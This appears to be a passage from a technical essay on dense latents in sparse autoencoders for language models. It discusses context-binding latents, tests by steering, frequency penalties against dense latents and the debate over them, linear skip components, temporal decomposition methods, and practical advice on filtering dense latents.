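Single ablations can also miss a function that several latents share. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the directions behind a chatbot's personas, used steering instead of ablation partly for this reason. In its preliminary check, ablating one latent rarely changed a behaviour already known to involve that latent. Sun and colleagues' method avoids part of the problem, because fixing the stream along a decoder vector also removes whatever the antipodal partner encodes. But with 20 or more overlapping lines, other nullspace latents could still carry much of the same signal. Ablating all ten directions at once, with and without the frozen denominator, would measure their total effect.

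### Latents that seem to change their topic

Context-binding latents are most noticeable in Gemma's middle layers. They stay active over many consecutive tokens. Sun and colleagues measured this by dividing a latent's average run length by the length expected if it fired independently on each token, which is $1/(1-p)$ for a latent with firing frequency $p$. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens would have runs averaging only 1.4 tokens by chance, so a run that spans several sentences is far longer than expected.

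Such a latent often seems to have a clear, specific subject within one passage but a different subject in the next. Its antipodal partner tends to activate in its place when the text changes topic.

| Antipodal pair | In one passage | In another passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12: 7541 and 2009 | Facts about a casino; the search for a buyer | Healthcare; a press conference |
| Layer 12: 14906 and 14599 | Descriptions of a game; teams and results | Sunrise; years or locations |
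| Layer 13: 15275 and 11449 | Children's mental health; mentions of a podcast | A restaurant chain's promotions; financial measures |

Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work like registers, which hold a marker for whichever idea is currently active. Under this hypothesis, a direction's meaning depends on the passage, as the meanings of "the former" and "the latter" do.

They tested this by steering. They gave Gemma passages of at least 400 tokens, each ending at a line break. For each latent in the pair, they collected phrases of five or more consecutive tokens on which it had fired. The model then wrote three continuations of the passage, one of them unsteered. For the other two, they removed the part of the residual stream at the last token that lay in the span of the two decoder vectors, then added one latent's direction at twice its earlier activation in that passage. Another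 language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, judged whether each continuation resembled the first latent's phrases, the second's, or neither clearly.

They scored each pair by its flips, the cases where steering changed the judge's verdict. A flip is correct if the new verdict matches the steering direction. The share of correct flips was 81.5% for the layer 13 pair in the table and 76.5% for the pair 14906 and 14599 in layer 12.

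If steering did nothing and continuations varied only at random, 50% of flips would be correct on average. A correct flip and a wrong flip would each have probability $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of a verdict for the first latent. Steering in two opposite directions also controls for general damage to the model, because damage alone would not favour the correct side.

The score leaves out every continuation whose verdict stayed the same, so it gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If steering flipped 50 of 500 verdicts and 40 of the flips were correct, the score would be 80%, but the net shift would be 30 continuations, or 6%.

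### What the best-scoring pairs can show

Sun and colleagues report that steering works reliably for "several" middle-layer pairs, and they examine the highest-scoring ones further. Selecting pairs for their high scores makes their rates look somewhat higher than they are. The plot includes pairs with as few as 40 flips, and with 40 flips a pair whose true rate is 70% has about a one in five chance of scoring above 75%. But chance alone is a poor explanation for the high scores, because a pair with a true rate of 50% would score above 75% less than once in a thousand tries if the flips are independent. So at least some of these directions very probably influence the text, at rates slightly lower than those reported. Retesting the selected pairs on new passages would correct the exaggeration.

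For 11 of these pairs, in layers 12 to 17, Sun and colleagues also compared two ways of judging the continuations. When the judge saw phrases from the same passage, it answered "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases. When it saw phrases from other passages where the same latents had fired, it did so in 53% to 80%. They take this as evidence that the meaning depends on context.

But the rise would probably occur under either explanation. A continuation of an article about a casino will resemble phrases from that article and have little in common with phrases about healthcare. A judge who sees only the healthcare phrases therefore has good reason to answer "unclear", even if the latent has one general meaning in both articles. The choice of pairs may also contribute, because a pair can score many correct flips only if the judge usually gives clear verdicts with same-passage examples.

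The pair 7541 and 2009 might separate background description, such as facts about a casino or a discussion of healthcare, from current events, such as a search for a buyer or a press conference. A language model asked to explain latent 7541 did no better than the judge across contexts. It gave specific answers, such as a particular book series or band, when shown five examples from one passage, but vague ones, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", when the examples came from five passages. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation of any latent may overfit a single passage, and that a general but uninterpretable feature is hard to rule out.

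They consider the steered text the best evidence for binding because it mentions specific ideas from the passage. The added vector cannot itself contain those ideas, since the same direction is associated with casinos in one passage and healthcare in another, so the model must retrieve them from earlier tokens. An attention head could do this by matching the steered token with earlier tokens that have a large component along the same direction, then copying from them. The head would still retrieve facts about the casino if the direction meant "background description", so specific continuations are also compatible with a general feature.

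A better test would use one description and one news event about the same casino, and vary which comes first in the passage. If a latent is a general feature for background description, it should fire on the description in both orders. If the latents act as a register that depends on the order in which topics appear, they should swap assignments when the order changes. If the assignments followed neither content nor order, both explanations would need revising.

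Steering along random directions is another useful control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which tests a direction for the language of the text, compares each intervention with a random vector of the same length. For context-binding latents, an experimenter would also need to collect the phrases with the highest and lowest values along the random direction in a given passage, then steer both ways. If this also produced 75% correct flips, the result would describe how Gemma reuses its context in general. The double-strength steering also needs a check, because it pushes the residual stream outside its usual range. Steering at the latent's normal activation should still produce a smaller effect of the same kind.

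### A causal test for position latents

Sun and colleagues did not intervene on the position latents. Their correlations and the experiment with inserted newlines are evidence about what these latents respond to, but not about whether later layers use their values. Zeroing or shuffling GPT-2's position embeddings disturbs all the model's position information at once, so it reveals little about any particular latent.

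The method for the language direction would transfer easily. If $\Delta$ is the average difference between the component's values in the target and source conditions, the intervention is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\Delta\,\mathbf{d},$$

where $\alpha = 1$ shifts the component by the typical difference and keeps it within a realistic range. For latent 4341, which fires at the beginnings of sentences, the source could be the fifteenth word of a sentence and the target the first. If Gemma uses this direction to judge how far a sentence has run, the intervention should make a full stop less likely. If the direction instead reflects the grammar of sentence openings, the model should become more inclined to continue with words that typically follow an opening, with no particular effect on the full stop.

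A random vector of the same length would not be a sufficient control. Adding a vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ changes the squared length of the stream by $2\,\mathbf{h}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}+\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2$. The first term is close to zero for a random vector, but it can be large for a dense direction because the stream often has a large component along it. The intervention could therefore alter the model's confidence through normalisation, as the nullspace latents do, and an apparent effect on full stops could be part of a change in every token's probability. Freezing the denominators of the later normalisations would separate this general change from any effect specific to full stops.

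A clear effect would be more conclusive than a null result. *Many Are My Names* points out that models can read the same information from more than one token, so a behaviour removed by intervening at one position may be restored by information at another. Gemma's attention heads can also attend directly to earlier full stops, and could recover the true sentence position in later layers even after an intervention has replaced it with a false one.

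## Attempts to train dense latents away or give dense signals their own component

People who train and use SAEs have to decide what to do with dense latents before anyone knows what most of them represent. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team changed the training loss to stop dense latents from forming. Other researchers prefer to keep the dense signals in a separate part of the dictionary.

### A penalty on frequency

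Smith and colleagues started from the JumpReLU loss, whose L0 penalty depends only on the sum of the firing frequencies. They replaced that penalty with

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat{\omega}_i\left(1+\frac{\hat{\omega}_i}{\omega_0}\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of latents and $\hat{\omega}_i$ is the firing frequency of latent $i$ in the current training batch. The first term is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second grows with the square of the frequency, and the constant $\omega_0$ sets the frequency at which it takes over. They tried values of 0.1 and 0.01.

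This penalty adds about $\lambda(1+2p/\omega_0)$ to the loss for each further activation of a latent with frequency $p$. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, that is $1.02\lambda$ for a latent that fires on one token in a thousand and $11\lambda$ for one that fires on half of all tokens. With $\omega_0 = 0.01$, the values are $1.2\lambda$ and $101\lambda$. A squared penalty without the linear term would add almost nothing for rare latents. Smith and colleagues advise against it because it leaves fewer latents at both ends of the frequency histogram and more around the mean.

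They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using instruction-tuning data, and compared them with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs. The new penalty largely eliminated latents with activation frequencies above 10%. The rest of the frequency histogram kept its shape, especially with $\omega_0 = 0.1$. At equal L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than for standard JumpReLU SAEs but compared favourably with the Gated and TopK SAEs.

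### Where the signal can go

The penalty changes the SAE and leaves the language model as it was, so whatever varied along a dense direction still varies there. The SAE may leave part of that variation in its reconstruction error. Take a normally distributed signal that an antipodal pair encodes, with $\lambda$ equal to a quarter of the signal's variance. The best threshold $\theta$, in standard deviations, is the point where an activation saves exactly what it costs:

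$$\theta^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(1+\frac{2p(\theta)}{\omega_0}\right).$$

| Penalty | Best threshold | Each latent active | Variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 only | 0.50 | 31% | 3% |
| $\omega_0 = 0.1$ | 1.01 | 16% | 21% |
| $\omega_0 = 0.01$ | 1.65 | 5% | 56% |

With $\omega_0 = 0.01$, neither latent is dense any more, but the pair now misses more than half of the signal. The penalty reduces density less when the signal is stronger. If the signal's standard deviation is ten times $\sqrt{\lambda}$, each latent fires on 46% of tokens under L0 alone, and still fires on 38% under one version of the new penalty and 24% under the other. Higher thresholds alone can't remove such latents. Since dense latents did largely disappear, either the dense signals at layer 20 are fairly weak compared with $\lambda$ or the SAEs encode them in another way.

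One other way is to split a latent. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$ and the common factor $\lambda$ left out, a latent with frequency $p$ costs $p + p^2/0.1$. A single latent at 0.5 therefore costs

$$0.5 + \frac{0.25}{0.1} = 3.0,$$

while five latents at 0.1, which take turns on the same tokens, cost

$$5\left(0.1 + \frac{0.01}{0.1}\right) = 1.0 .$$

L0 is 0.5 in both cases. Splitting the latent into five cuts the penalty by two-thirds, whether or not the pieces are interpretable, and uses only four more latents out of 131,000. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the new loss may just divide each frequent latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret, and that Gated SAEs might be doing the same.

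However, five latents that read the same direction can't each cover a separate range of values, because a latent fires whenever its encoder's projection exceeds a threshold. To split the signal, their encoders must also respond to something else, such as the topic, which distorts their activations. The penalty doesn't directly train the encoders to do this, because Smith and colleagues pass its approximate gradient only to the thresholds. In a discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a developer explains that training the other parameters this way had worked less well. A frequent latent's threshold rises first, and other latents may then take over the values it no longer covers.

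One could find out what happened to the dense signal by measuring how well the penalised SAE reconstructs activations within the dense subspace of a standard SAE. A large error would mean that the penalised SAE had dropped the signal. If the error is small, the decoder vectors should show how the signal is represented. Several latents that have nearly the same decoder vector but rarely fire together would suggest that the signal had been split among them, while a slight tilt toward the dense subspace in hundreds of decoder vectors would mean that it had spread across the dictionary.

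### Why the interpretability score needs weights

Developers usually report the average auto-interpretation score over all latents, with equal weight for each. A hundred dense latents in a dictionary of 131,000 hardly affect that average, although they may supply a large share of the latents active on any token. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each score $s_i$ by the latent's firing frequency $p_i$:

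$$S_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

This is the average score over all activations in a text, so it reflects what a person sees when looking up which latents are active.

Smith and colleagues describe a pathological dictionary of $M$ latents to show how the plain average can hide uninterpretable latents. $N$ of the latents fully reconstruct the $N$-dimensional activations, and each of the other $M-N$ fires on one particular pair of adjacent tokens. For Gemma 2 9B, $N$ is 3,584. If $M$ is 131,072, and the token-pair latents score 0.8 while the others score zero, the plain average is 0.78, which looks excellent. But if the 3,584 uninterpretable latents are always active and one token-pair latent is active alongside them, the weighted average is about 0.0002.

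No one would release that dictionary, since its L0 is in the thousands, but a milder case could pass unnoticed. Suppose a dictionary has an L0 of 100, and 50 uninterpretable latents that score 0 each fire on half of all tokens. If all the other latents score 0.8, the plain average still rounds to 0.80, while the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.60.

The plain average showed no clear pattern among the trained SAEs, with Gated and TopK SAEs slightly ahead at some sparsity levels and the JumpReLU variants slightly behind. On the weighted average, SAEs with the frequency penalty tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. The weighted score fell as L0 rose for most designs, but for SAEs with the frequency penalty it began to rise again beyond a certain L0. Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this rise.

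The weighted average has a useful property that they don't mention. If a latent with frequency 0.5 splits into five latents with frequency 0.1 and the same score, the total contribution stays the same. Splitting can therefore raise the weighted score only if the pieces are easier to explain than the original. Higher thresholds, however, can raise it even if nobody understands the dense latent any better, because at equal L0 they give less weight to a poorly scoring dense latent and more to the others.

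The score may also be biased against dense latents. A language model writes an explanation from example passages, then uses it to estimate the latent's *highest* activation in each new passage. The score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values. A latent that fires at the start of every sentence will reach a similar maximum in most passages, which leaves little variation to predict, so it could score badly even with a perfect explanation. Scoring estimates of the activation at each token would suit such latents better.

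### The argument over removal

In a comment under Smith and colleagues' post, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq asked how they knew the frequent latents weren't basis directions of a dense subspace or of a common multidimensional feature. He would expect such latents to fire often and look uninterpretable at a glance. If they were basis directions, splitting them into rarer latents could take the dictionary further from the model's own features, even if the interpretability scores improved. He also called the penalty ad hoc, because it didn't follow from any mathematical definition of what an SAE should find.

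One member of the team replied that something like this was quite plausible. They had released the idea because others might find it useful, and would have checked it further if they had been continuing with SAE work. Another responded to the criticism that the method was ad hoc by arguing that makeshift training methods have often worked surprisingly well in machine learning, and that using them is fine if the evaluation measures what people care about. Bushnaq agreed in principle but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure this.

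His doubt looks justified, since Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with frozen random encoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives some support to his suggestion about basis directions, reporting that the dense subspace recurs across random seeds while the individual latents do not. Latents whose directions depend on the seed are poor candidates for labels. But the penalty makes the subspace harder to recognise without giving it better axes.

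Sun and colleagues present their results as a challenge to penalties of this kind. They argue that dense latents reflect features that are dense in the language model itself, so researchers should look for methods that can find features whether or not they are sparse. They suggest SAEs with capacity set aside for dense subspaces, as well as methods that seek sparsity in the circuits that connect features or in the model's parameters. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both this paper and the earlier post on the frequency penalty. That post already listed the possibility that some dense latents are legitimate and others pathological, in which case a penalty on frequency alone would suppress both kinds.

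The case against removing dense latents is strongest for the classes with good evidence behind them, such as the alphabet latents or the latent whose direction affects entropy. But most dense latents are still unexplained, and if some of them are mixtures of sparse features, splitting them would be an improvement. The frequency penalty treats mixtures and genuine dense latents alike, and nobody has yet shown which it splits. Smith and colleagues didn't test their penalised SAEs on steering or probing, which might have revealed a loss of useful information.

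How much the missing signals matter depends on what the dictionary is for. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, wrote in the same discussion that he was happy to treat SAEs as fancy clustering with a loose link to the model's mechanisms. A dictionary without dense latents may be more convenient for quickly listing hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but it is incomplete for anyone who wants to account for everything the model computes.

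### Letting a linear part carry the dense signals

A direct way to set capacity aside is to add a small linear component to the SAE:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ have only $r$ columns each. This component is active on every token and pays no sparsity penalty. It has to be small, because with as many columns as the activation has dimensions it could copy the input and leave the latents with nothing to do.

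The loss favours using these $r$ dimensions for dense signals. In the example with $\lambda$ at a quarter of the signal's variance, an antipodal pair under the L0 penalty leaves 3% of the variance unexplained and is active on 62% of tokens, for a total loss of

$$0.03 + 0.25 \times 0.62 \approx 0.19$$

times the variance. One linear dimension would eliminate all of it. For a strong feature present on 0.1% of tokens, the SAE pays a penalty of only 0.00025 on the same scale, so giving that feature a linear dimension would save several hundred times less. The dense latents should therefore mostly disappear once $r$ is large enough. If the roughly 105 dense latents at Gemma 2 2B's last layer were all antipodal pairs, about 50 dimensions would be enough. The component would, however, absorb a shared direction of many sparse features as readily as a true dense feature. Its own axes would also be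 arbitrary, so someone would still have to work out what it contains.

Transcoders can use a full linear component, because copying the input doesn't reproduce an MLP's output. McDougall and colleagues added one to many of the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}.$$

Adding the linear part improved reconstruction at a given L0 for both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. McDougall and colleagues also traced which latents influenced the model's prediction on one test prompt, and fewer latents accounted for the same share of the influence when the transcoder had the linear part. This is good evidence that part of what an MLP does is better left to an always-on component. They did not compare firing frequencies, but they released transcoders with and without the linear part,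 so anyone can. The difference would probably appear below the 10% threshold, because their training also penalises frequent latents.

Two simpler methods transform the activations before training the SAE. For both, I can use the loss to predict how often latents will fire, but I am not relying on measured counts.

The first method averages the activations at each position over many texts, then subtracts that average from every activation at that position. At GPT-2 small's layer 0, this removes the position vector exactly, apart from a constant, so the 50 or so positional latents there would have nothing left to encode. In deeper layers it removes only the average effect of position, so signals that depend on both position and content remain. Information about the distance from the last full stop also remains, because sentences start at different places in different texts. The method can't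 correct positions beyond the longest context in its sample, because it has no averages for them.

The second is whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. A strong dense signal then loses its advantage over weaker ones. A rare feature keeps more of its own, because its values are large compared with their standard deviation. If a feature is present on 0.1% of tokens with a fixed size, and nothing else varies along its direction, that size is about 32 standard deviations. A normally distributed signal exceeds three standard deviations on only 0.3% of tokens. At the same L0, an SAE should therefore spend more of its activations on rare features and fewer on dense signals. (Features in superposition share directions, so the contrast would be much smaller in practice.)

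Whitening doesn't make a dense signal easier to interpret. It moves more of the signal into the error and removes the differences in variance that would otherwise make the SAE more likely to learn one set of axes than another.

### Separating slow context from new information

Some dense signals change slowly. For example, the topic that a context-binding latent seems to follow can last for many sentences. An ordinary SAE encodes each token independently, so it has to encode the topic again each time.

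Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that using the SAE loss amounts to assuming that latents are independent from one token to the next and that the number of latents needed stays the same throughout a text. Neither assumption holds in the two language models they examined. Activations took up more dimensions later in the context, and up to 80% of the variance at a token lay within the span of the previous 500 activations. Some overlap is expected by chance, since the span of 500 random vectors in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would capture about 22% of an unrelated vector's squared length. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline for this or a similar reason, and conclude that context explains most of the signal.

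Temporal Feature Analysis divides each activation into two perpendicular parts. An attention mechanism computes a direction from the earlier activations, and the component of the current activation along that direction is the predictable part. The remainder is the novel part, which the method encodes sparsely, as an SAE does. Only the novel part has to be independent over time. The main results concern how well the predictable part follows sentence structure, story events and dialogue turns, and don't include a count of dense latents.

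The method should affect some classes of dense latent much more than others, as a comparison with position subtraction shows.

| Dense signal | After subtracting average positions | With a predictable part |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the context | Average effect gone | Mostly in the predictable part |
| Position in the sentence | Still present | Predictable until a sentence ends |
| Current topic | Still present | Predictable until the topic changes |
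| Whether the token is a meaningful word | Still present | Largely in the novel part |
| First letter of the next token | Still present | Largely in the novel part |

If this is right, the sparse code for the novel part would still contain dense latents for grammar and for the next token. If those latents disappeared, that would suggest the predictable part was capturing more than slow context. Counting the dense latents in each class, using Sun and colleagues' tests, would help check what the method separates.

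*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for the same kind of structure in individual latents. After a latent fires, the signal along its decoder vector fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. Adding a contribution from earlier latent activations also helps reconstruct the current activation. At a lag of one token, the fitted weights are mostly positive, so a latent's past activity tends to continue in the same direction.

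Firing frequency would understate a latent's density in an SAE that carried such contributions forward. Suppose a topic signal is present on 30% of tokens, in runs of 20. An ordinary latent for this signal fires on 30% of tokens, but one that fired only at the start of each run, and whose contribution then persisted, would fire on 1.5%. It would be sparse by the usual definition, although it reconstructed the same dense signal. The fraction of tokens on which a latent *contributes* to the reconstruction would be a better measure of density for such an SAE.

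Anthropic described a more radical change in June 2026. To study long transcripts without sorting through thousands of activations, many of them for syntax or specific tokens, researchers in its Fellows Program averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in each conversation turn and trained an SAE on these averages. They compared it with an ordinary SAE on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. It picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, whose descriptions often mention specific phrases.

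Averaging over a turn should remove many dense signals. In a long turn, high and low values of sentence position nearly cancel, and the remainder is almost the same for every turn, so the decoder bias can absorb it. Topic survives averaging because it persists across the turn. Anthropic gives no firing frequencies for these SAEs, and per-turn frequencies wouldn't be comparable with the usual per-token ones. A feature that occurs independently on 0.1% of tokens appears at least once in 18% of 200-token turns, so it could look dense when measured per turn, unless averaging makes it too weak to activate a latent.

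### What the Gemma Scope 2 team chose

Gemma Scope 2 is the clearest case of developers adopting removal as standard practice. McDougall and colleagues modified the 2025 recipe for it. Their main penalty pulls the number of active latents towards a target $L^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\left(\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 - L^\star\right)^2 .$$

Here $\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$ is the number of latents active on a token. The penalty on this number, like the ordinary L0 penalty, can't target dense latents specifically, so a second penalty discourages them. The two penalties let the developers set L0 and the spread of frequencies separately, whereas a single formula controlled both in the 2025 experiment.

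Other developers have kept dense latents. The Qwen-Scope dictionaries use TopK, which has no sparsity penalty to modify. Anthropic's researchers tried to interpret the densest units of their cross-layer transcoder. There is no common standard, so two dictionaries with the same width and L0 can handle dense signals very differently.

### Before filtering dense latents out

Users of an existing dictionary can also drop its dense latents afterwards by ignoring every latent above some frequency. The effect depends on how the developers trained the dictionary, so it helps to check that first. In Gemma Scope 2, a filter at 10% will remove little or nothing, but an absence of position latents there doesn't mean that Gemma 3 lacks position signals. It is worth testing whether a probe can decode position from the reconstruction error.

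For other dictionaries, published frequencies may not apply to the text being studied, because density depends on the corpus and the context length. It is worth recomputing the frequencies on that text and checking the size of the activations. If a latent is dense only because of many weak activations, like the first-token latent in GPT-2 small, a higher threshold would remove those and keep the useful ones.

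A fixed cutoff can also separate an antipodal pair unless the filter treats the pair as a unit. If one latent fires on 12% of tokens and its opposite on 8%, a 10% cutoff removes half of a signed signal and leaves the other half looking like an independent sparse latent.

Dense latents cause problems in analyses of which latents fire together. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, examined a common test for hierarchy, which treats latent A as the parent of latent B if A is nearly always active when B is. One of their latents lay close to the first principal component, fired on 20% of tokens and had no visible meaning. The test classed it as a parent of most of the interpretable sparse latents they considered. Density alone can't explain this, since an unrelated latent that fired on 20% of tokens would be active for only a fifth of another latent's activations. Either the dense latent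 tends to fire where more specific latents do, or the result partly reflects their architecture, which lets a latent fire only when its assigned parent does.

Cao and colleagues suggest a second condition that catches such cases. They train a linear probe to detect when the supposed child fires, then check that the decoder vectors of both latents align with the probe's direction. For the ten latents that the dense latent covered best, the dense latent's alignment with the probe was very low. Adding this condition is better than excluding dense latents from the start, because a dense latent for a broad grammatical class could be a real parent.

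A user who plans to edit the model's activations should also test the filter on the language model itself. They can replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, with and without the dense latents, and compare the prediction loss. Setting the latents to zero would exaggerate the damage. A latent that is active on 40% of tokens with a typical value of 5 contributes 2 on average, so deleting it shifts the average reconstruction by that amount. Replacing each dense latent with its average value removes the information it carries without causing this shift. If the loss still rises sharply, the user can hide the dense latents when listing active latents but should keep them in the reconstruction.
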